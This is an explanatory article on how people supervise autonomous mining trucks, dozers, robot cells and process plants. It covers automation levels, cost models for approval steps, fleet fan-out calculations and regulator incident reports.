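# Human oversight of autonomous industrial robots: when operators should be in the loop and when supervision becomes nominal

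## Autonomous machines in mines and factories, and the people who supervise them

Autonomous industrial machines haul rock, drill holes, load lathes or do other physical work without a person steering each movement. People oversee them by setting their tasks and limits, watching them, and stepping in when something goes wrong. According to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026), the Japanese equipment maker Komatsu says it introduced the first commercial driverless haulage system in 2008. Factories had robots working behind fences decades earlier, and refineries and chemical plants have long used automatic controllers to adjust valves continuously. As machines took over the work, many of the people moved into control rooms or onto on-call lists. Their employers often still name them as a safeguard, but how well they can serve as one depends on what information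 reaches them, how fast it arrives, and what they can then do about it.

### One truck, from excavator to dump

A haul truck carries ore or waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump and drives back empty. Komatsu's 930E, one of the large models, carries 290 tonnes. A driverless truck does this inside an *autonomous operating zone*, which the NSW Resources Regulator, the mine-safety authority of New South Wales, defines in *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) as a designated area in which machines may run in autonomous mode. The definition comes from the international standard ISO 17757. To set up a zone at its Bagdad mine in Arizona, Freeport widened roads, upgraded its data network, built a new command center and isolated the area, according to the trade journalist Charles Pitts. By August 2025 it had 33 driverless trucks at work there, with seven staffed trucks still running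 in a separate area.

The cycle begins when the truck receives a destination and a route over digitally mapped roads. Rio Tinto's trucks in Western Australia follow pre-defined GPS courses through haul roads and intersections, according to Mining Monthly. Control-room staff can redirect a truck at any point. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state regulator WorkSafe WA, describes a night shift in which the control-room operator directed a truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under the excavator's bucket.

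As a driverless truck moves, the system reserves a stretch of road ahead of it, which the industry calls the *permission line*. The line follows the truck's intended path, so it shows upcoming turns, and the truck brakes if another vehicle crosses into it. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a white paper for the Australian coal industry (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), describes how people nearby are supposed to keep clear. People still drive water carts, graders, dozers and light vehicles in the same zone. Each of these vehicles has a screen showing the positions of the driverless trucks and their permission lines. Each also broadcasts its own position, and the system projects a protective boundary around it.

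The truck relies on its own sensors to detect fallen rocks and vehicles whose transmitters have failed, since these don't broadcast their positions. The trucks at Heidaigou, a coal mine in Inner Mongolia, carry lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras, according to Soha's *Phát hiện 100 xe tải không người lái nối đuôi nhau*, a Vietnamese compilation of official Chinese statements. In the Western Australian case, the sensors detected a water cart in the truck's path, but at about 40 km/h the truck could not stop in time, and the two collided. The cart's driver had the screen in the cab but did not fully understand where the truck was going. The turning loop was in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground.

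Controllers oversee the trucks from a control room. One controller told the researcher Pascoe, whom Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, that a single person looks after 25 trucks on average. Controllers reassign, slow and stop trucks, handle requests for access to the zone, and talk by radio and telephone with the crews in the pit. They do not see the road surface, so if a ramp is slippery, someone in the pit has to tell them before they can slow the traffic. Mining companies are also moving control rooms from the mine to remote operations centres, which makes the problem worse, according to the white paper.

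### A robot cell at night, and a process plant

A fence protects people from the robot in a robot cell. The gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens it. In a typical machining cell, a robot arm takes a metal blank from a rack, places it in a machine tool, waits for the cut, moves the part to a gauge and sets it down on a pallet. Before leaving for the night, a technician fills the rack, replaces worn tools and starts the program, and the cell then runs with nobody watching. If a tool breaks or a part slips from the gripper, the controller halts the cell and sends a message to whoever is on call. That person can read the alarm, perhaps look through a camera, and then drive in or leave the cell idle until morning. Some installations allow a restart from home. Running the cell unwatched is defensible because a halt interrupts production but normally endangers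 nobody, as long as everyone is outside the fence. A technician who goes inside to free a jammed part is exposed to danger again.

Refineries and large chemical plants are staffed around the clock, but few of the staff handle the process directly. Automatic controllers compare temperatures, pressures, flows and levels with their set points and adjust valves to correct any difference. Operators in a control room monitor trends and alarms on screens. They can change a set point, start a pump, control a valve manually, or send a colleague to inspect equipment. A separate safety system shuts the process down without operator approval if a measurement crosses a fixed limit. But such a plant often cannot simply stop. A reactor whose contents give off heat may keep heating up after the feed stops, so the cooling has to keep running. Operators therefore have the best chance to help well before the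 automatic shutdown, while a slow drift is still easy to correct, provided they notice it.

### The terms

All of these people except the sleeping technician exercise *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals and limits, watches, and intervenes, while the machine handles the moment-to-moment control. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe an example from Australian coal mines that use semi-autonomous bulldozers. An operator at a remote desk assigns a dozer to a strip of ground and drives the first push by remote control. The dozer then repeats the push by itself until it has finished the job or made twelve passes. The operator must then reconnect. At one site, a single operator supervises up to four dozers.

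A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot carry out an action until that person decides or approves. At one mine, when a truck's assignment to tip its load failed, the truck waited for a controller to check the signal lights and tip it remotely. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself but the person watches and can stop or change what it does. The controller with 25 trucks is ordinarily in this position. Autonomous mode, as the standard defines it, involves this degree of separation, because the operator may supply a destination but the machine performs all its safety-critical functions without the operator's help. A person is *out of the loop* when he or she no longer follows what the machine is doing. This is intended for the technician of the robot cell at night, but it can also happen unintentionally to a controller absorbed in a telephone call.

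"Human-in-the-loop" can have other meanings outside machine supervision. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of factory research, uses the term for systems that adapt to a worker's fatigue or feedback. A factory may have such a system and still let its robots act without anyone's approval.

A machine's *operating domain* is the set of conditions for which its builders have designed it and shown that it works. The Shengli East No. 2 coal mine in Inner Mongolia runs 260 driverless trucks, but *无人驾驶矿卡加快规模化落地* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Economic Daily* (经济日报), acknowledges that recognition and emergency handling have limits in extreme weather and on damaged roads. A truck that meets a washed-out ramp may be outside its operating domain while still inside its mapped zone, and someone has to notice when this happens.

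A *safe state* is a condition, often standstill, in which the machine presents no unacceptable danger. Western Australia's code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), calls for systems that shut down to a safe condition when an element fails. Standstill is not always a safe state, however. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the regulator WorkSafe WA, describes two trucks that stopped, as the protocol required, when a communications trailer failed. The mine sent two operators to recover the trucks manually, and the trucks drove forward while the operators were trying to board.

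The last kind is *nominal supervision*, in which an employer assigns a supervisor who could not, or in practice does not, change the outcome when it matters. In one incident that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues collect, a truck lost traction at 47 km/h on a ramp, apparently because someone had overwatered the ramp, and came to rest against a bank of earth nine seconds later. A controller with two dozen trucks on the screen and no view of the ramp could hardly have done anything useful in that time. The same controller might have prevented the slide by slowing the trucks earlier if someone in the pit had reported the water. One person can therefore be a real safeguard against a hazard that develops over half an hour but only a nominal one against the skid that follows.

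### How many there are

Driverless haulage has grown quickly, and its centre has shifted from Australia to China. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues put the world total for 2022 at 1,070 trucks, 706 of them in Australia. S&P Global (2023) cited a figure of nearly 1,600 for May 2023 from the analytics firm GlobalData. According to the trade outlet Mining Technology, GlobalData then counted 2,080 in July 2024 and 3,832 in July 2025. Mining Technology at the time expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. The latest count, in GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), is 5,684 as of July 2026, with 3,843 in China. That total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which are equipped to run driverless but may still have a driver, so the number running without one is lower by an unknown amount.

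Even so, these trucks are a small minority. The *Surface Mining Equipment Industry Report 2025* (2026) estimates that the world's surface mines, excluding quarries, had 240,313 large machines at the end of 2025, 62 percent of them trucks. GlobalData's total would be roughly 4 percent of those trucks, which number about 149,000.

The Chinese figures are larger and harder to reconcile. Xinhua's *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining* quotes an official of the China National Coal Association as saying that open-pit coal mines had 88 autonomous vehicles in 2020 and more than 4,000 in 2025. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) also gives "more than 4,000" for the end of 2025, but it credits unnamed industry statistics that may well be the same ones, so the two articles should not be counted as separate confirmations. According to 经济日报, suppliers in China had shipped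 nearly 8,500 driverless systems by the end of June 2026. One supplier, EACON, claimed to have more than 3,100 trucks in operation, and another, CiDi, claimed to have shipped more than 1,900. Shipments include exports and systems that are awaiting installation or already retired. But EACON's claim alone equals four fifths of GlobalData's count for all of China, which suggests that GlobalData misses trucks, that the companies count generously, or both. A cautious estimate is that several thousand autonomous trucks are running in China and somewhat more than 5,000 trucks are equipped for autonomous operation worldwide.

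Company claims about the trucks' performance deserve more suspicion than the counts. Staff at Shengli East No. 2 told 经济日报 that their trucks work about as efficiently as human drivers. For Yimin, another mine in Inner Mongolia, SlashGear's *These AI-Driven Trucks Are Doing A Lot More Than Just Moving Coal* relays a figure of 120 percent of human productivity from a trial of nine trucks, and describes the operation as one with "zero humans". That phrase is true of the trucks, which have no cabs, but it is a poor description of a mine. The NSW Resources Regulator points out that people still enter autonomous zones to inspect, maintain and repair machines and to maintain roads, and the Yimin article itself mentions road repair alongside the haulage.

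Any worldwide total for 2026 of factories that run with few or no people, known in the trade as "lights-out" or "dark" factories, would be a guess. An owner may use the term for a plant that runs this way for only one shift or on one line, with maintenance staff and a loading dock at work next door. Academic surveys do little to fill the gap. Pereira and colleagues, for example, cover only the open, peer-reviewed literature and exclude proprietary industrial systems, where most such lines would be.

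Most driverless trucks now work in China, but the detailed public accounts of how people supervise them, and how supervision fails, come largely from Australian regulators and from researchers who read their files. In one case in 2018, an autonomous drill rig crossed into an area where people were working because someone had entered its boundary wrongly. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, and the operator stopped it about 15 metres from a manned drill. A year later, at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a trainee under instruction was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers, each with four cameras feeding the desk. One of them reversed into an excavator with a man in the cab and, as the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* records, pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways. Both sites had a supervisor at a screen with the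 means to stop the machine, which raises the question of when a supervisor changes the outcome.

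## Which decisions should wait for a person

The dozers at Wilpinjong could reverse without the trainee's approval. If their designers had required it, three machines would have repeatedly stood idle while one person checked the camera images. Every approval step involves this kind of trade-off, and engineers were looking for a principled way to make it long before driverless trucks existed.

The oldest method compares the abilities of people and machines and gives each task to the better performer. The psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a well-known list of these abilities in 1951. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, includes a version in which people are better at recalling relevant things they learned long ago, at inductive reasoning and at judgement. Machines respond faster, apply great force more smoothly and are better at deduction. The list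 helps to explain why a machine should brake a truck and a person should decide what to do about a flooded ramp. But it contains no numbers, and many tasks require both human and machine strengths.

Many companies skip the comparison. They automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, or they give each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. Either way, the operator tends to end up with a mix of radio calls, failed assignments and jams, which nobody designed as a job.

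Aviation has a stricter rule. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, permits designers to automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing human involvement or situation awareness (knowing the present state of the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next). The rationale is that users must stay in control because they are ultimately responsible and automation can fail. Taken literally, the rule would forbid driverless haulage, since taking the driver out of the cab reduces human involvement. This reasoning also depends on the responsible person being able to control the outcome, which is in doubt when one operator supervises 25 trucks.

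### Ten levels, and then four stages

Most later writers start from the scale of automation levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm with its own sensors that a person controls from a distance. Murky water and poor communication made it hard to steer such a machine movement by movement, so engineers gave part of the job to a computer. One arm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could unscrew a nut by turning it, pulling to test whether it had come free, and repeating the turn if it had not. The arm then returned control to the operator, who could also take over at any time by pulling on the control stick. Such an arm is neither manual nor fully automatic, and Sheridan explains in his book that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that a system must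 be one or the other.

In the form that later writers usually reproduce, the scale runs as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
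| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only when the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Suppose a crusher breaks down and a loaded truck needs another destination. At level 4, the system recommends a stockpile and the control-room operator has to enter the new route. At level 5, the operator only has to accept the recommendation. At level 6, the truck changes route after, say, thirty seconds unless the operator objects. At level 7, it changes route immediately and the system notifies the operator. At level 8, the operator would have to check a log to learn that the route had changed. The operator is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at levels 6 and 7. From level 8 upwards, the operator can easily drop out of the loop because the system no longer has to report its actions.

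Moving from level 5 to level 6 replaces the operator's approval with a veto, so a truck that would have waited while the operator was on the telephone now goes ahead. If the operator doesn't respond, an approval step wastes time, whereas a veto fails to stop the action.

A single number is still a poor description of a machine that does several different things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded automation separately for four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The grades for the two machines described earlier are below.

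| Stage | Driverless haul truck | Robot cell at night |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic for positions and obstacles; people in the pit report the state of the road | Automatic for part size and machine faults; a camera helps only if somebody looks |
| Analysing it | The system predicts conflicts between vehicles; a person works out that a wet ramp will be slippery | The controller compares each part with its tolerance |
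| Deciding | The truck decides to brake; the operator decides to slow the traffic or close a road | The controller decides to halt; the technician decides whether to restart |
| Acting | Almost entirely automatic | Automatic, except for clearing jams and replacing tools |

The truck's problem with slippery ramps arises at the information-gathering stage, because the automatically collected information leaves out water on the road. An approval button at the deciding stage would not fix this, but a moisture report from the water cart might.

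Parasuraman and colleagues judge a proposed design first by its effects on the mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills of the people who work with it. They then consider the automation's reliability, the consequences of its decisions and how easy the system is to integrate. Many engineering projects instead start with reliability and consider the operator last. Parasuraman and colleagues start with people because automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. A truck driver who moves to a control room has a different job, and may lose the feel for a skidding truck that made his or her judgement valuable.

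Automation seems to need the most care when it chooses what action to take. Across 18 experiments, more automation generally improved routine performance but made people perform worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely where automation went beyond helping people analyse information and began to choose the action. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a simulated-flight experiment that fits this pattern. In the partly automated condition, the computer located and identified a target, while the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, which is some evidence that people stay more alert when they still have a decision to make. However, the experiment took place in a simulated cockpit, and a fast response to a monitoring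 task does not show that the pilot would have rejected a wrong target, as an operator approving an industrial robot's actions would need to do.

### When a failure is better left to the automation

Whether a person or a machine is the better judge of a failure also depends on how often failures happen. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) shows how to compare the two by expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability. The comparison requires the probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the automation miss failures or raise false alarms, and the benefits and losses from right and wrong decisions.

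Let q be the chance that a failure is present. The person misses a share u of failures and the automation a share v. On healthy equipment, the person raises a false alarm in a share x of cases and the automation in a share y. If G is what one gains by catching a failure instead of missing it, and K is the cost of a false alarm, the person is the better choice when

q·(v − u)·G > (1 − q)·(x − y)·K

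The left side is the benefit of the additional failures the person would catch, and the right side is the cost of the person's additional false alarms. In an invented example, a person or an automated system could judge whether a conveyor bearing is overheating. The person misses 2 percent of failures and the automation 5 percent, but the person raises false alarms 3 percent of the time and the automation only 1 percent. Catching a failure is worth $100,000, and a false alarm costs $1,000. If one check in a hundred involves a real failure, the left side is $30 and the right about $20, so the person should decide. If only one check in a thousand does, the left side falls to $3 while the right stays at about $20, so the automation should decide. The result changes because failures are rarer and false alarms on healthy bearings therefore count for more, even though the person is just as good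 at the job.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A mine that could not survive one very large loss might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

### What an approval step has to earn

In an approval step, the machine proposes an action and a person approves or blocks it, so the decision depends on the judgment of both. The same reasoning gives a test for whether an approval step is worth having.

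Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong and L the loss if it goes ahead. Without an approval step, the expected loss per action is p·L. With one, the person catches a share d of the wrong actions, so the expected loss falls to p·(1 − d)·L. But the person also blocks a share f of the good actions, each time at a cost B, and the wait costs C every time. Approval pays if the loss it avoids is larger than these two costs together:

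p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·B + C

Suppose, using invented figures, that one proposed action in a thousand is wrong (p = 0.001) and that a wrong one costs $1,000,000. The person reviewing the actions blocks 2 percent of good ones (f = 0.02) at $5,000 each, and every approval costs $200 in delay. Review then costs about $300 per action, $100 for wrong blocks and $200 for delay.

| Share of wrong actions caught (d) | Loss avoided per action | Cost per action | Result |
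|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $800 | $300 | Approval gains $500 |
| 0.3 | $300 | $300 | Roughly breaks even |
| 0.2 | $200 | $300 | Approval loses $100 |

So an operator who catches one wrong action in five leaves the operation worse off overall, even after counting the occasional million-dollar loss prevented. A manager who remembers the catches will probably overrate the approval step, because delays and mistaken refusals are less memorable.

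Better machines make an approval step harder to justify. With d held at 0.8 and everything else unchanged, approval is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about one action in 2,700 is wrong. In practice, d falls as machines become more reliable, because people check them less.

Mostly, d stays high when the approver has information the machine lacks. An approver who sees the same sensor readings that led the machine to its proposal will often agree with a wrong one. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals from different space-robotics companies. One valued a human check because people on the ground could verify what a satellite sensed. Another wanted designers to ask in which situations the person or the machine would have more information. Five interviews from another industry cannot establish how often a check works, but that question applies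 well to a mine, where a grader driver on the ramp may have information that neither the truck nor the control room has.

People can also make f larger than a designer expects. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers on automation, describes a laboratory experiment in which people far less capable than the automation felt they contributed too little, which might lead them to intervene more often than necessary. One of the space professionals worried about operators "grabbing the stick" and burning all the propellant. Another's company had let people abort an operation to increase trust in the system, even though an abort at the wrong moment could raise the risk. In such a case, the harm from blocking an action goes far beyond some lost production, and B may be as large as L.

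The inequality assumes that a caught error costs nothing further, and it puts a money value on losses that may include a person's life. Very few mining companies will know the value of d for their own mines. But an employer who installs an approval step for economic reasons has implicitly claimed that d is above the break-even point, and the arithmetic makes that claim explicit. Employers may also have other reasons. Smith and colleagues report that one company gave astronauts tasks that did not need them, so that they would feel involved in a long mission. This may well be good for the astronauts, but it should not count as a safeguard.

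### Time, reversibility and novelty

The time available can settle whether a decision should wait for a person, without any estimate of probability. If a truck has four seconds to avoid a collision and a person needs twenty to understand the situation, d is practically zero, and waiting may cause the loss it was meant to prevent. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees described a mission where communication lagged by an hour or more and operations lasted only minutes, so everything had to happen autonomously. Mines have no such lag, but an operator who is dealing with another truck can also respond too late. How long a takeover takes is a separate question, to be answered mostly by experiment.

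Delay matters even when nothing dangerous is happening. If other trucks queue behind the waiting one, C in the invented example might rise from $200 to $900. Approval would then cost about $1,000 per action, and even the operator who catches 80 percent of the errors would no longer be worth waiting for.

*Reversibility* matters mainly because it lowers L. If staff can undo a wrong action for $10,000, the good operator saves an average of only $8 per action, against a cost of $300, so it makes more sense to let the machine act and correct the occasional mistake afterwards. This holds only if somebody notices the mistake while it is still cheap to correct. A load of waste on the ore stockpile is a nuisance for an hour, but the error is hard to reverse once the loader has mixed the waste in and the plant has started to process it.

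The value of p becomes doubtful in unfamiliar conditions. A failure rate measured over two dry years is a poor guide to the first week of flooding. If the chance of a wrong action outside the operating domain were 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, even the weak operator with d = 0.2 would avoid an average loss of $10,000 per action, at a cost of about $300. The case for asking a person is therefore strongest in unfamiliar conditions, provided that the person can find out more than the machine did. One of the companies in the interviews planned to fly its first mission of a new type largely under human control and use the data to build more autonomy later.

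A machine can request approval in novel conditions only if it detects that they are novel. A truck that classifies a washed-out ramp as ordinary will not request approval. People or instruments outside the truck must therefore do part of the detection. For instance, a rule could suspend automatic routing on certain ramps in heavy rain, even if no truck has reported trouble.

A veto is a middle option between asking first and never asking. It usually causes less delay than approval because the machine does not wait for an answer, but it also catches fewer wrong actions because an inattentive operator lets everything through. Suppose that a veto catches half of the wrong actions and costs $20 in delay, while approval catches 80 percent and costs $200, with p, f and B as before. If a wrong action costs less than about $240,000, neither check is worth its cost and the machine should act without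 one. Between $240,000 and $600,000 the veto is the better choice, and above $600,000 approval is. These thresholds depend on invented figures, but the order, from no check to veto to approval as wrong actions become more costly, is likely to apply more generally where approval both catches more than a veto and costs more.

### Six decisions

Applied to mines and factories, these considerations suggest the following division.

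| Decision | Time available | If the decision is wrong | Novelty | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for an object on a haul road | Seconds | A needless stop costs some production | Low | Leave to the machine |
| Correcting a small drift in a process temperature | Seconds to minutes | The next correction can undo it | Low | Leave to the machine |
| Sending a truck to another dump because of a queue | Minutes | The truck can turn round, or staff can move the load | Low | Watch and veto |
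| Slowing the cut in a robot cell as a tool wears | Minutes to hours | The cell produces some scrap | Low to moderate | Watch and veto |
| Reopening a ramp to driverless trucks after a storm | Hours | A truck may slide into another vehicle | High | Approve |
| Activating a new boundary for an autonomous drill rig | Hours | The rig may enter an area where people are working | High, since each boundary is new | Approve |

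The first row covers only the decision to stop. Whether to drive on once the truck has stopped in front of the object is a separate decision. If the truck cannot identify the object, a person should normally approve driving on, because there is now time to look and a mistake may be irreversible. Designers can often let the machine add protection on its own but require a person's approval before it removes any. The exception is equipment that is dangerous to stop, such as a reactor that still needs cooling.

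Whether a robot cell's proposed change should wait for a person depends on the shift. By day, a technician can see the change on a screen and object. At night the technician is asleep and cannot veto it, so the decision is left to the machine. The owner then has to set limits within which the cell may adjust itself, and have it halt outside them.

For the drill rig, a second person's approval would be much more useful if they compared the boundary coordinates with a survey or with what the crew could see on the ground. In the 2018 case, someone had entered the boundary incorrectly, and an approver who looked only at the screen might have accepted it too.

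A simpler rule would sort decisions by risk alone. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose full machine autonomy for low-risk routine work, human supervision for moderate risks, and a human final decision for high-risk operations such as controlling surgical robots. This works fairly well for the ramp and the drill boundary, where there is time to think. It is wrong for emergency braking and the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant, where the stakes are high because there is no time to ask a person. Liu and Xu also insist that human choices must actually affect the outcome. By that standard, when a high-risk decision has to be made in two seconds, people should exercise control only in advance, by setting the limits and testing the brakes.

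### Are levels too coarse to guide design?

Critics have long complained that a level on a scale gives a designer very little information. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agree that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match observations of real work. They want research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems of people who design real operating environments. That criticism also applies to the 18 experiments, and it is a good reason not to treat the boundary at the deciding stage as a law.

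The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale from human control to computer autonomy, because it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. He proposes treating the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for a high degree of both. For example, a driverless truck could steer and brake by itself while still letting people set precise speed limits for each ramp, see a clear preview of its route and stop it immediately. A less automated truck with a confusing screen might give them less control.

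Sheridan replies in his book to the complaint about design that the original report was never meant to provide such guidance. This is a fair defence of the 1978 scale, which only had to show that there was something between manual and automatic. It is weaker for the 2000 model, which Parasuraman and colleagues expressly offered as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent, so critics are entitled to ask whether it works as one. The better defence is that the model's four stages can show where a problem lies even when they do not solve it, as with the wet ramp. There is also a practical case for the levels between the extremes. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, published in *Ergonomics* in 1999, reports an experiment that explored such levels in a dynamic control task as a way to keep operators involved and reduce the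 trouble they have after dropping out of the loop.

A designer still has to settle details that the levels of automation don't specify. The semi-autonomous dozers with their twelve-pass limit are around level 7 on the ten-level scale during the passes and at level 5 in between. Even with those levels fixed, the designer has to decide why the limit should be twelve passes rather than three or fifty, what the operator should check before reconnecting, and what happens if several dozers finish at the same moment.

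## Supervising a fleet from a control room

If two dozers finish their twelve passes together, one stands idle until the operator gets to it, and the mine loses a few minutes of production. A delay is more serious when a machine needs help while still moving. The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how often the machines need attention, how long each intervention takes, and whether the operator can tell that something is wrong.

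### What the operator sees and hears

A haulage controller works from several screens of maps, truck assignments and alarms. Dozer operators rely more on video. At Wilpinjong, according to the NSW Resources Regulator, the operator had four camera views of the selected dozer and a small side panel with two views of each of the others. Another screen could show the whole work area from above.

The map on a haulage controller's screen is a model of the mine that people have to keep up to date. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, 2023) reports interviews with 25 employees of a Western Australian mine about the work that driverless trucks had left for people. That work included building these virtual models, clearing objects that the trucks had detected, and calling trucks into the loading area. If nobody has entered a change to the mine in the model, the controller will not discover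 it by watching the map more carefully.

Much of the rest arrives by radio, by telephone or in person. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that the pit crew cannot see whether the controller is already on another call, and may not realise how long the previous request will take. A warning about a slippery ramp can therefore wait behind a routine access request.

A controller can't see that a road is wet unless someone calls to report it. Operators of underground loaders have a similar problem, according to a study in *Track 8*, a volume of mining-congress proceedings. They had difficulty preventing the tyres from slipping because they could not see the road clearly from the control room, so the mine fitted a camera to the rear of the loader. Each operator ran between one and three loaders, but a controller with 25 trucks would hardly have time to look at 25 more camera images.

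### How many machines one person can supervise

In robotics, *fan-out* is the number of machines one person can supervise before some must wait for attention. It depends on two times. Crandall (2009) defines *neglect time* (NT) as the expected time a vehicle keeps performing acceptably without contact with the operator. *Interaction time* (IT) is the average time the operator must spend on the vehicle to restore or maintain that performance.

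Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive the fan-out from these two quantities. The operator attends to a machine for IT, and the machine then runs alone for NT. Over one such cycle it takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time. Since the operator has only one person's time to divide, the largest number of machines is the inverse of that fraction:

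fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT

In an invented example, a driverless truck runs acceptably for 20 minutes (its neglect time, or NT) and then needs one minute of the controller's time. Each truck takes up one minute in 21, so one controller can supervise 21 trucks, a number called the fan-out. When it rains, trucks lose traction, stop for objects they cannot classify and fail to complete their assignments, and NT falls to 6 minutes. Each truck then takes up one minute in seven, and the fan-out drops to 7.

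However, the 21 trucks are still on the road, and together they need three controllers. If there is only one controller, and trucks that need help stop and wait, the controller can release one truck a minute. Each truck then runs for six minutes before needing help again, so on average six trucks are running, one is being helped and fourteen are waiting. A mine that staffed its control room for dry weather would lose most of its production, and the controller would be under pressure to clear each truck as fast as possible.

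Even this is too optimistic, because the calculation uses averages. It works best when the machines' problems are unrelated and spread over the shift. Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume that the robots perform independent tasks. Trucks that share a ramp are not independent, and a cloudburst reaches them all at once. If all 21 need a minute of attention at the same moment, the last one waits 20 minutes, even if the rest of the shift is calm. The shared ramp does help the controller in one way, because a single speed restriction slows every truck that uses it. If somebody reports the water in time, that restriction might replace 21 separate actions.

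Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge other complications. Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If it doubles to two minutes in the dry-weather example, the fan-out falls from 21 to 11. Neglect time depends partly on the operator, since someone who distrusts a robot will intervene sooner. Slowing the robot down also lengthens neglect time, but this is no improvement if the robot's task is to reach a destination.

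For a mine, the most important problem is deciding what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich mostly measure it by a robot's progress towards its goal. By that measure, a truck descending a wet ramp at 47 km/h can score very well even when it is about to slide. Its neglect time may be 20 minutes for production but only a few seconds for safety, and a company that calculates its staffing from the production figure has not shown that anyone can respond in time to a safety problem.

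### Waiting for an operator who has not noticed

The basic formula also leaves out waiting. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds it to a simulation of one person controlling several drones. Course slides about that work, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), explain the three kinds of wait. A vehicle waits while the operator works out its problem and carries out a solution, while it is queued behind other vehicles, and while the operator, having lost situation awareness, has not yet realised that the situation has changed.

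A simple way to include these delays is to add the average extra wait, W, to the interaction time:

fan-out = (NT + IT + W)/(IT + W)

The result is the fleet size at which an average of one machine is either waiting or receiving attention at any moment. The following figures are for the same invented trucks with an interaction time of one minute, rounded down to whole trucks.

| Conditions | No extra wait | One-minute wait | Two-minute wait |
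|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (NT = 20 minutes) | 21 trucks | 11 trucks | 7 trucks |
| Rain (NT = 6 minutes) | 7 trucks | 4 trucks | 3 trucks |

In practice W grows with the fleet, because more trucks make longer queues, so the table probably makes the larger fleets look better than they are.

Cummings and Mitchell found reductions of a similar size. Including the waits lowered their predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, and loss of situation awareness was the main cause of delay. They also examined management by exception, a highly automated arrangement in which the operator intervenes only when something needs changing. Even with the shorter queues expected from this arrangement, the time operators took to notice a problem reduced capacity by 36 percent. Driverless haulage is more like management by exception than remote driving. The percentages come from simulated drones and should not be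 applied to trucks, but any controller would recognise the cause of the delay.

### Twenty-five trucks and a telephone

For the thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), Pascoe interviewed the controller who described looking after 25 trucks. According to the interview, as quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the controller also planned all the work for those trucks, helped by one *builder*, a colleague who maintains the virtual model of the mine. The controller called the work "relentless". A controller who did nothing else would have 2.4 minutes per truck in each hour. If each interaction took one minute, with no waiting, each truck would have to run unaided for 24 minutes at a time.

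Controllers also have many other tasks. Chirgwin (2021), in *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, observed seven control rooms at four Australian mining companies over six years, some with staffed fleets and some with driverless ones. Running a fleet involved an average of 232 tasks. The controller had some part in 122 of them and was responsible for carrying out 52, about three times as many as anyone else. In the autonomous rooms, something needed doing every few minutes, often before another task was finished. All the controllers Chirgwin interviewed had to write manual shift reports, although the fleet systems already recorded most of the information. Some also ran a staffed fleet alongside the driverless one.

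These extra duties reduce the fan-out. If calls, reports and other tasks take 40 percent of the shift, one operator can supervise 12 trucks instead of 21 in the dry-weather example, and four instead of seven in the rainy one.

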